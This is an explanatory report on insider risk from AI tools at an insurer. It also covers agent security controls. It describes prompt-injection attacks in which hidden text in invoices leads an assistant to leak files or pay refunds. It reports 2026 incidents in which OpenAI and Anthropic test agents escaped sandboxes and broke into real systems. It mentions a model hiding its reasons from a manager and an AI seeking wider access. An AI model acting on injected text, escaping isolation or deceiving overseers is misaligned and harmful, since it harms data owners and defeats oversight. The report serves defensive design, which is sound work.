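The same misuse takes less effort with an AI tool. A handler curious about large settlements once had to open files one at a time, and might have stopped after thirty. The insurer's assistant can search all 200,000 and summarise the interesting ones in reply to a single request. To demonstrate deliberate theft, researchers at DTEX, a company that sells staff-monitoring software, used simple prompts to take data out of business systems through an AI agent. The preparation took as little as 10 to 30 minutes, according to SC Media's *AI tools pose insider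 threat risks as integration accelerates*. This shows that such theft is possible, but not that it is common, and DTEX has a commercial interest in the threat. The researchers blame software flaws, but also weak access policies and monitoring, which a software update would not fix.

An assistant also brings together access that used to be spread across systems. Before the insurer had one, claim files, email and payments each had their own screens and often their own passwords. Martin and Mercer observe that organisations choose AI systems because they can process large volumes of data quickly, which requires wide access. They expect that access to widen further through privilege creep, in which a user keeps gaining access and never loses any. An AI system might even persuade an administrator that it needs more access to finish its task.

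Finally, the records become harder to interpret. If the assistant works with the handler's credentials, the log shows her name beside an email to a repair firm whether she ordered the email, the assistant sent it unprompted, or a hidden instruction in an invoice caused it. A guilty handler can then blame the assistant, which STRIDE calls repudiation, and an innocent one may be unable to clear herself. SC Media notes that organisations may struggle to trace a breach unless they log prompts and agents' actions.

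Prompt logs could also make misuse easier to prove. A stored prompt shows what a handler wanted to know about his neighbour's claim, while an ordinary file log records only that he opened it. This works only for tools whose prompts the insurer keeps, which excludes shadow AI.

### How common the misuse is

Verizon's breach counts depend less on opinion than surveys do. Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 (3.4%) of the 22,625 confirmed breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. Employees' errors, such as sending a document to the wrong person, caused another 1,750. Outside attackers caused most of the rest.

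These figures probably understate insider misuse. Its share was nearly 8% in the 2024 edition, and Verizon attributes part of the fall since then to changes in who supplies its data and how well they can detect insiders. The suppliers include forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, who seldom get involved when a handler pastes a medical report into a chatbot. Verizon has also begun to collect more records in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns, which adds outside attacks to the total and so lowers every insider percentage. Martin and Mercer argue more generally that capable insiders hide what they do, and that organisations then mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders.

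Data loss prevention (DLP) software comes closer to the everyday cases. It examines outgoing data and raises an alert when the data matches a rule, such as a string of digits that looks like a bank account number. In the DLP records that Verizon analysed, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025, and its share had quadrupled from the previous year. Verizon also broke down about 858,000 alerts involving generative AI tools by type of data. Source code was by far the most common type, and 3.2% of alerts involved research or technical documents.

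Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices (at least once every 15 days), up from 15% a year earlier. The press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents this as a tripling of unapproved use, but the report's 45% includes authorised use, so it doesn't show how many employees misused AI.

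Zscaler, a security company that inspects its customers' internet traffic, has published far larger numbers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Zscaler's customers transferred 18,033 terabytes of data to AI applications in 2025, and that the company identified over 410 million DLP violations involving ChatGPT. A violation means only that some data matched a rule. One employee can trigger the same rule many times, and rules sometimes misfire, so the total is not a count of leaks. Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 38% of the data transferred, and ChatGPT for 21%. An employee correcting the grammar of a letter to a claimant may not think of it as sending data to an AI company.

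### What the surveys measure

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which DTEX sponsored, draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. These organisations lost an average of $19.5 million a year to insider incidents. Negligence accounted for $10.3 million of this, malicious insiders for $4.7 million and stolen credentials for $4.5 million. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in the previous study. They contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days, according to Ponemon's *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026).

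Every organisation in the sample had suffered at least one material insider event, so $19.5 million is not what a typical organisation loses. The total also includes the cost of outsiders logging in with stolen credentials, and without them it falls to about $15 million. Part of the remainder is deliberate spending, since the study counts monitoring and incident response software as costs.

Small companies have particular reason to doubt these averages. The average for organisations with fewer than 500 staff is $8.9 million a year. At the insurer, that would be more than $22,000 per employee, a loss its accountants would have noticed.

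The $10.3 million for negligence also does not measure AI misuse. Ponemon's examples of negligence include unsecured devices and forgotten software updates, and the published summary gives no separate amount for AI. The 67 days also cover all kinds of insider incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* nevertheless describes the negligence as "driven by shadow AI". It also attributes 53% of the cost to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to deceived employees. Ponemon reports these percentages as shares of incidents. They do not fit the dollar figures as shares of cost, because 27% of $19.5 million is about $5.3 million, not the $4.7 million reported for malicious insiders.

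A survey by IO, a business resilience company, asked cybersecurity managers in Britain and the US about their most significant incident or near-miss of the past year. Of those who had experienced an incident, 25% named employees' misuse of AI as the primary cause, and 24% named phishing. Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Employee AI misuse emerges as major security risk* concludes that misuse of AI is now the greater risk, but gives no sample size. If each manager in a random sample named one cause, the sample would need about 19,000 managers for a gap of one percentage point to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The answers also mix real damage with near-misses, and IO's examples of misuse range from leaking confidential information to connecting AI to a business system without approval.

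The technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% ranked data leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, while only a quarter ranked AI-generated phishing among theirs. Yet 55% had encountered such phishing in the past year. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that people worry less about phishing because it is familiar and filters catch much of it. That is plausible, so an insurer can learn more from the survey about which threats are new to security staff than about which are likely to cost it money.

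More than half of O'Reilly's respondents said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. This fits the DLP records, so the practice is probably widespread. Much less is known about the resulting harm. Shadow AI Watch (2026), an anonymous website, reports that clients of CyberCX, a digital forensics firm in Australia and New Zealand, have for the first time called in its investigators over data spills into AI tools. That would be better evidence than another survey, but the report is second-hand and doesn't give the number of cases.

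### Banning AI tools or supplying them

The insurer could forbid all AI tools except its own assistant, or forbid AI altogether. A ban is easy to announce, and software can block well-known chatbots on company computers. A ban also makes it clear to staff whether they may put a medical report into one of these chatbots.

The usual objection to a ban is that blocked staff find another tool, a warning Infosecurity Magazine attributes to the DTEX report. For example, a handler can photograph her screen and give the picture to a chatbot on her own phone. The insurer's DLP software would record nothing, and the drop in alerts would make the ban look successful.

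If convenience motivates most deliberate misuse, as Verizon's figures suggest, a good approved assistant under a proper contract should draw people away from public chatbots. According to Shadow AI Watch, the security company Netskope found that the use of personal AI accounts fell from 78% to 47% as organisations introduced approved tools. Verizon's figure for non-corporate accounts fell only from 72% to 67%. The two companies have different data, and neither comparison shows that approved tools caused the change. An approved assistant also won't deter employees who are motivated by money.

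Approving an AI assistant for employees also has drawbacks. Business accounts usually come with a promise that the supplier will not train its models on customers' prompts or documents. Loukides doubts these promises, because AI companies want data so much that some have bought failing startups to get it. This is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that a supplier has broken its promise. A more certain drawback is that employees can look up a neighbour much more easily, because the assistant has to be connected to the claim files to be better than a public chatbot at the insurer's work.

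A company can also approve AI tools by accident, because suppliers add AI features to software it already uses and sometimes switch them on by default. Zscaler recommends turning these features off until someone has reviewed them.

Written rules seem to help in O'Reilly's survey but not in IO's. In O'Reilly's, 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy said shadow AI was widespread there, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. In IO's, organisations with at least 250 staff were more likely than those with fewer than 100 to have a formal, enforced policy (46% against 36%), but no less likely to report that staff had built AI into workflows without the security team's knowledge (24% against 21%).

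Neither result is strong evidence. O'Reilly's 17% is fewer than 20 people, and someone who considers a policy comprehensive may also tend to believe that colleagues obey it. IO compared large companies with small ones. Large companies have more employees who might build something in secret, so a useful policy could have kept the figure from being higher.

A ban alone looks like the weaker choice for the insurer, whose handlers read and write documents all day. The insurer would do better to provide the assistant, block the known alternatives, and restrict what the assistant can open. A firm whose staff have little use for AI could reasonably choose a ban alone.

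### Whether an agent is an insider

The assistant that emailed claim files to repair firms did harm using access the insurer had given it. In DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), chief executive Marshall Heilman argues that agents have delegated authority, persistence and reach, and that companies should monitor their behaviour and hold them accountable as they do with people. Only 19% of the organisations in the Ponemon study classify agents as equivalent to human insiders.

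Another survey found a higher figure because it asked a different question. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* reports that 45% of organisations class AI copilots and generative AI tools as an insider risk. The survey covered 725 IT and security professionals, according to Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026). A company can class a chatbot as an insider risk because staff leak data through it, without regarding the chatbot itself as an insider.

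Martin and Mercer make a more careful case, noting that their definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also compare humans and AI systems on the characteristics that distinguish one insider from another, and several apply well to AI. An AI system has some level of access and competence, and an outsider can manipulate it, as in prompt injection. It can be harmful from the start or become harmful later, for example because well-meaning developers keep modifying its instructions.

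The comparison is weakest on motive. People who assess an employee's trustworthiness ask whether she means well, but Martin and Mercer accept that this question is less clear-cut for a system whose output depends on its training data and instructions. They describe four cases of AI systems acting like insiders, including a language model that traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. In their view, three of the four, including this one, can be explained without a humanlike intention to deceive. They were writing about models from early 2025, and they add that few cases had come to light partly because nobody was looking.

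An employer can discipline a handler, and the threat of discipline may restrain her, but it is unclear whether an AI system could be held to account in any meaningful sense. Heilman's proposal therefore needs a person who is accountable for each agent. However, an AI system is easier to examine than a person. Martin and Mercer think that testers with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, whereas it takes much longer to form a reliable view of a person.

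Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs in people. This is another reason to be cautious about applying those practices to software.

The comparison with an employee is useful for administration. The insurer can give the assistant its own identity in the logs, name an employee who is responsible for it, and withdraw its access when the job ends, as it would for a departing employee. In O'Reilly's survey, the top worry about agents was excessive permissions or the lack of an obvious owner. Loukides warns that even these steps will be difficult, because login systems are built for identities that stay stable over time, while agents hand work to other agents and models. Vetting for loyalty and threatening dismissal have no obvious equivalent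 for software.

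## Limiting what an AI system can reach and do

An employer can limit what software is able to do even when they cannot verify that it will act in their interests. The insurer's refund cap works this way. There may be hundreds of ways to make the assistant ask for a wrongful refund, and the insurer's team will have thought of only some of them. But they all end in a request to the same payment service, so a single check there covers them all.

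### Principles from 1975

Shared computers raised the same problem half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that tests of many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could access information they had no right to see. Nobody knew a complete method for building a large system without such flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course. Three of them matter most for an AI assistant.

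Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. The insurer's assistant has to read the claim it is working on but has no reason to delete claims, so it should not have permission to delete them.

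Separation of privilege means that an action requires two keys held by different people or programs. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. "No single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open the lock. Those three causes correspond closely to careless, deceived and malicious employees, and the principle works even if no one has described what such employees might do.

Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the insurer forgets to list a tool as permitted, the assistant cannot use it and a handler complains the same day. If the insurer instead keeps a list of forbidden tools and forgets one, nobody may notice because everything seems to work.

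### Identities, keys, sandboxes and connections

The insurer can apply least privilege to the assistant only if its other systems can distinguish the assistant from the staff. An assistant that logs in as a claims handler has all the handler's permissions. If the assistant has its own identity, the payment service can check the assistant's permissions as well as the handler's, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take.

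*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an appointment-booking assistant that has no more access to calendars than its user has, so the user cannot use it to pry into a colleague's schedule. However, an instruction hidden in someone else's calendar entry can still make the assistant misuse that access.

Credentials can also expire. The insurer might issue the assistant a key that opens one claim for 15 minutes. A thief who copies the key can use it only until it expires, and an assistant that follows a hidden instruction cannot use it to open other claims. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, because the permission may have changed since. A key that lasts for a year has the same weakness. Short-lived keys do not prevent harm within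 the 15 minutes, and they make the service that issues them a more valuable target.

A sandbox is an environment where a program runs without access to the rest of the company's systems. If the assistant writes code to add up a spreadsheet of claims, the code can run there. For an agent that answers questions from databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a sandbox won't make the agent any less useful. They add that it does not stop information from leaking through the agent's answers.

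Limits on outgoing connections apply fail-safe defaults to the network. The assistant's computer might be allowed to contact only the payment service, the email server and the model supplier. This blocks many ways of sending data out, but data can still leave through a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the system allows email, a hidden instruction can still cause the assistant to send sensitive data in a plausible message. The insurer could restrict email further by letting the assistant write only to addresses on the policy record.

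Saltzer and Schroeder call the underlying goal confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The insurer cannot fully achieve this with a rented model because the model runs on the supplier's computers, so text from the claim files leaves the company whenever anyone uses the assistant. After that, the insurer has to rely on its contract to govern what happens to the text.

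The insurer can require a second person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a new bank account or an email that sends documents outside the company. The approver should look at the claim file itself. If she sees only the assistant's summary, a hidden instruction that misled the assistant may mislead her too.

### What a £5,000 cap guarantees

Suppose the assistant can pay out at most £5,000 in refunds in any 24 hours, and staff discover and stop wrongful refunds within three days. The largest possible loss through refunds is then £5,000 × 3 = £15,000. The insurer can work this out without knowing how likely an attack is or what it would look like. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because legitimate refunds use up part of the cap.

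If the cap's running total resets at midnight, misuse that starts on Monday evening and lasts 72 hours falls on four calendar days, so the maximum rises to £20,000.

The three-day figure is the weakest part of the calculation. A handler who steals £5,000 every day will probably leave a shortfall in the accounts that somebody notices. If she steals £200 a day, nobody may notice for a year, and by then she will have taken £73,000 without coming near the cap. A second cap on the yearly total would limit this loss, but it must be high enough to allow a year's honest refunds, so a patient thief could still steal within it.

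Companies with far more security staff than the insurer have taken much longer than three days to detect an incident. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of three security incidents at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. If the insurer took 90 days to discover a theft of £5,000 a day, it would lose £450,000.

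A second payment route also makes the bound wrong. The assistant might be able to raise the approved value of a claim, after which the ordinary claims system pays the difference by bank transfer. If that route has its own £5,000 daily cap, the maximum loss in three days doubles to £30,000. If it has no cap, the calculation no longer gives a maximum loss. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every protected object. Applying it here means finding every way that money can leave.

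An administrator who can raise the cap can remove the protection, and so can anyone who steals or borrows her login. The insurer can separate this privilege by requiring two people to approve any increase. That does not help if both are dishonest, or if the second approves whatever the first proposes.

### Why a cap on files works less well

The insurer might also limit the assistant to opening 500 claim files a day. A thief who uses the assistant for three days then gets at most 1,500 of the 200,000 files, or 0.75%, which is less reassuring than the £15,000 figure.

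Some files are far more sensitive than others, whereas every pound is worth the same, so a thief who looks for the medical reports of well-known people can do great harm with 20 files. The insurer may recover stolen money from the thief or through its own insurance, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. The harm from a disclosed file can continue for years after the insurer has stopped the theft.

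The limit is also hard to set. If all 400 employees share it, each can open little more than one file a day through the assistant, which makes the assistant almost useless. If each employee has a separate limit of 500 files a day, it still restrains a single dishonest handler, but a fault that affects everyone's sessions could open 400 × 500 = 200,000 files in one day, the entire archive.

Counting files can also understate how much private information leaves the company. A list of every claimant with a particular illness is a single document, but it could disclose more than 500 complete files about dented cars would. The cap is still worth having because it slows wholesale copying, but the insurer also needs controls on which documents the assistant can open.

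### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Caps reduce how much an attacker can take through prompt injection. A designer can also prevent the injected text from reaching any model that can do harm. Filters that try to recognise malicious text are easier to add, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to such defences can get past them.

An attacker can steal claim files through prompt injection only if a single process can access private data, read text the attacker controls and send data out. The insurer's assistant meets all three conditions when it summarises an invoice, because it can also open other claim files and send email. The insurer could split the work between a process that reads strangers' documents but has no access to email or other files, and one that sends email but never reads strangers' text. Refund fraud requires only a process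 that reads a hidden instruction and can use a payment tool.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | At the insurer | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A policyholder asks for a form and the model picks the right link | Nothing, if it is in a document, because the model reads no documents |
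| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | The model plans to read an invoice and then write to the policyholder | Change what the letter contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple value | One model per invoice reports whether the invoice is for repairs | Falsify the answer for that invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | The second model extracts the garage's address, which the first uses without seeing it | Falsify the address |
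| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then calls tools and tool-less models | The program reads the invoice, extracts the amount and requests a refund | Change the amount, but not the steps |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The model turns a question into a database search and answers from the results alone | Influence the search, if it is in the question |

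Planted text can still have some influence in most of these designs, but the remaining harm is of a familiar kind. If text planted in an invoice can change only that invoice's amount, the result is a forged invoice, which insurers have long investigated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example for software that screens job applications. If a separate model reads each CV, applicants can still exaggerate their own experience but cannot make the system reject everyone else.

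They work through ten applications in this way, arguing that each design is useful and secure. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on today's kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several of the designs. This suits the insurer, whose assistant has only a few jobs.

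### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL is a working version of code-then-execute that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 at Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work. If a claims handler at the insurer asked it to refund a repair invoice and tell the policyholder, it would proceed like this:

1. A "privileged" model sees the handler's request, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, pays the refund and sends the email.
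2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the invoice to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of the value as the program uses it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a written policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action. One policy might require the bank account for a refund to come from the policy record.

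A line hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return a false amount, but it cannot add a step to the program. This is true no matter how the attacker words the line, so the insurer doesn't need a collection of known attacks.

However, CaMeL trusts the person making the request. If a dishonest handler requests a refund that a policyholder is not owed, the privileged model writes a program that pays it. The refund cap covers that case.

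The labels can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking and notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. It presents an alternative with a machine-checked proof. Such a proof covers how labels follow values through a program, but the insurer cannot use it to check whether someone trusted the wrong source when writing the policies.

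### What the tracking costs

Researchers usually measure how much these controls hinder an agent's ordinary work with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks, plus versions in which an attacker has planted instructions. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the ordinary tasks on CaMeL and on CaMeLoT, their extension of it. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a different defence, and *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that plans before it acts, with and without checks on where its data came from.

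| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | CaMeL | No attacks run | 49 of 97 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | CaMeLoT | No attacks run | 51 of 97 |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| *SPA* | SPA without data checks | 4 of 949 | 53.0% |
| *SPA* | SPA with data checks | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |

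The tests use different set-ups, so only figures from the same test are comparable. CaMeL, for example, completed 49 tasks in one set-up and 29 in another. In the last two tests, the stricter system stopped a few more attacks but completed about half as many ordinary tasks.

Some of the failures have little to do with security. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 tasks failed on both systems because the model's program did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better. But both systems blocked another 17 tasks for breaking a policy, even though no attacker was involved. In the SPA test, about 53% of trials stopped at the data checks, typically because the program was about to pass a value from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. The insurer would face this problem constantly, since almost every refund depends on an amount in somebody else's invoice.

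Newer designs recover some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's policy checks halve its usefulness on the banking tasks. With its checks on, their own agent completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL does with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that can try another route after a refusal. On a different benchmark, it completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks across three models, and none of 720 attacks succeeded.

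CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about the order of events, such as "no refund before a handler has approved it". CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, has the model repair it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had deliberately chosen rules that are hard to express in CaMeL.

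These systems also require someone to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees what a tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, treats this as a modest, one-time job, but the insurer would have another document to update whenever a supplier changed a tool.

According to *APPA*, the strongest current models already resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without any added defence. A score of zero on those attacks may therefore reflect the model as much as the defence. The case for CaMeL rests more on its structure, which does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

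### When isolation failed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies discovered that systems they had thought were isolated were not. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, many of which should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

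The sandbox depended on a service that could reach the internet, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, other staff repaired the supporting service after an outage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. A security alert on 19 July led to the full investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

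The news prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment, the internet connection was live without either company knowing.

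In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) reports that the company also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after these incidents and another in a British government test.

Anthropic first judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for how Anthropic trains its models, but a working block on outgoing connections would have stopped the break-ins either way.

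The two failures need different tests. The insurer could catch a live connection like Anthropic's with a small program inside the sandbox that tries to open an outside website every morning and raises an alarm if it succeeds. That test would probably not have revealed OpenAI's problem, which involved unknown flaws in a service the sandbox was allowed to use. Finding such flaws takes skilled testers, who will find only some of them.

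OpenAI is responding by adding controls so that one compromised program or service cannot, by itself, open a path to the internet. This applies the principle of separation of privilege to a network. OpenAI is also starting to test its isolation continuously against simulated attacks.

Both cases suggest to the insurer that a diagram showing no connection is poor evidence that no connection exists. They can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would break out, because both companies had reduced the usual safeguards and set their models to attack things, whereas the insurer's assistant handles claims.

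### Lost work, tired approvers and growing permissions

Every limit prevents some legitimate work. The refund cap already delays payments after a storm, and an attacker can cause the same delay by using up the day's allowance. When CaMeL refuses an action, the insurer can send it to a human handler, as it does with refunds above the cap. The handler can then confirm an invoice amount that CaMeL's policy will not accept on its own.

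That solution creates more work for the people who approve requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded approvers may let unsafe actions through, and that even an alert approver can miss data hidden in invisible characters. A supervisor who approves 200 refund requests a day, nearly all of them correct, will soon stop reading them.

The insurer should therefore ask for approval less often, and only when the answer matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that ask a person only when an action fails a check on where its data came from. They needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an agent without such checks, and completed the same share of tasks. A supervisor who used to see 200 requests would see about 77 to 133. That is still too many to read carefully, so the insurer might also exempt small refunds to accounts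 it has paid before from approval, while still counting them towards the daily cap.

The privilege creep that Martin and Mercer expect also weakens limits over time. Someone might give the assistant access to a second mailbox for a project and not remove it when the project ends. Someone might also raise the daily refund cap to £50,000 after a bad storm and forget to lower it, so that three days of misuse could cost £150,000.

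Expiry dates deal with much of this by applying fail-safe defaults to time. The access or higher cap lapses unless somebody renews it, and forgetting to do so will at worst annoy a handler. But renewal can become a habit, just as approval can. It helps to show the person renewing a permission how often the assistant has used it, because a permission that nobody has needed for three months is easy to refuse.

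### What the limits still assume

Like the refund cap, the other limits work only if they cover every route to the harm, neither the assistant nor any single employee can switch them off, and someone notices slow misuse. They also depend on less obvious conditions:

- The people who write the policies have trusted the right sources. If a fraudster can change the bank account on the policy record, a rule that trusts the record will help him.
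- Several limits do not depend on the same service, password or administrator.
- The harm comes from something the assistant does. If the assistant wrongly tells a handler that a claim is valid and she pays it from her own account on the claims system, the assistant's refund cap does not apply.

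## Governing the data an AI system can use

A cap on how many files the assistant can open still leaves it 200,000 claim files to choose from. The insurer can also reduce how much data there is to take. Data governance means making and enforcing decisions about what data exists, who owns it, who and what may use it, for how long, and how the organisation records changes to it. A written rule that staff must delete old claims counts as governance only if the claims are actually deleted.

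Data governance helps against unknown threats because an attacker cannot take data from the insurer that it does not hold. If the insurer deletes 120,000 claim files it no longer needs, a dishonest handler, an instruction hidden in an invoice or an attack not yet invented can expose at most the remaining 80,000. The deleted information may still exist elsewhere, since a claimant's hospital keeps its own copy of the medical report.

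In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It recommends many of the practices below but does not test them. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the guidance is for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a company of 400 people has to decide how much of it to adopt.

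### Inventory and classification

An inventory lists each data store, what it holds, why the company keeps it and which employee is responsible for it. This limits the harm from forgotten data, such as a folder of scanned passports left over from an old project. The insurer can enforce the inventory by letting the assistant search only the listed stores, so anyone who wants to make another store searchable has to register it. This works only if the assistant has no other way to reach unlisted stores.

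The time needed to inventory data depends largely on the level of detail. If the insurer has 60 data stores and describing each takes two hours, the first inventory takes 120 hours. Listing all 200,000 files at a minute each would take more than 3,300 hours. The insurer can start with the stores it wants to connect to the assistant and leave the rest disconnected until someone has time to describe them.

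Data classification means labeling data by how sensitive it is, so that one mistake is less likely to expose the most sensitive data. Software reads the labels and enforces restrictions, such as refusing to attach a file marked "medical" to an outgoing email. The NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of a medical report would keep the "medical" label. However, a letter based on twenty files has to take the strictest label among them, and if that happens often, staff will look for ways to remove labels.

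All this assumes that the labels are right. If 1% are wrong, the insurer has 2,000 mislabelled files. It has to look for labels that are too lax, because handlers complain only about labels so strict that they cannot do their work. If 1% of the files marked "ordinary" are really medical, a reviewer who reads 200 files with that label at random has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%, of finding at least one medical file. The insurer can also treat any unlabelled file as medical until someone has checked it.

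### Minimisation and retention limits

Minimisation means collecting and using only the data that a task needs, which limits how much any disclosure can reveal. The surest way to enforce it is to leave unnecessary questions off the form. If the data is collected anyway, software can remove the unneeded fields before the AI system receives the file. Both methods require knowing in advance what the task will need. For an insurer, this is easy with a claim for a cracked windscreen and harder with one for an injury that may get worse.

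Removing details can make an AI system less useful. The NSA and its partners suggest masking, which replaces names and numbers with realistic false ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of ways to protect systems that retrieve documents for a language model. In one of them, anonymising names and similar details reduced the share of relevant passages that the search found by up to 35%. The study still reported leakage rates of 17% on medical conversations and 33% on company emails with anonymisation.

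The data that the insurer's AI systems need depends on the task. A model that sorts claims by type of repair doesn't need names, but an assistant that answers a handler's question about a particular policyholder does. Fraud detection may need more data than either, because repeated claims show up only in old files.

A retention limit sets a date on which the insurer deletes data, which reduces the harm from a break-in years later. A scheduled program should do the deleting, since few people remember to delete old claims. The program also needs the location of every copy.

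Deletion can destroy evidence that a lawsuit may require, or that an investigator may need to establish what a handler saw months earlier. Insurers can suspend deletion for files in a known dispute, provided somebody later lifts the suspension. It is harder to preserve evidence of misuse that nobody has discovered yet. A 60-day limit on the assistant's logs would erase the start of an incident that went unnoticed for about three months, as one at Anthropic did.

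The joint guidance contains the same conflict. It recommends an append-only record of changes to data, which people can add to but not edit, but also notes that an organisation may need to delete old material. One way to do both is to keep the record separate from the content. The insurer could delete a medical report but keep an entry showing when it arrived, who changed it and when the insurer deleted it. That entry can settle a dispute about dates, but not about the report's contents.

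### One claim file in seven places

Suppose a handler asks the assistant whether a claimant's back injury is covered. The claim file, or part of it, may end up in all of these places:

| Place | What it holds | Who may be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims system | The whole file | Staff with permission to open it |
| Search index | Copied passages from the file | Anyone who can ask the assistant a question |
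| Prompt | The passages that match the question | The model, while it writes the answer |
| Supplier's servers | The prompt and the answer | The supplier's staff, within the contract |
| Answer | A summary of the injury | The handler and anyone she forwards it to |
| Log | The question, the passages and the answer | Whoever administers the logs |
| Training set, if someone reuses the logs | Many such exchanges | Possibly anyone who uses the resulting model |

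The file's permissions may not carry over when it is first copied into a search index. To build the index, software splits the file into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the handler asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors. The claims system controls who can open the original file, but the passages in the index have no such protection unless the person who built the index stored the permissions with them.

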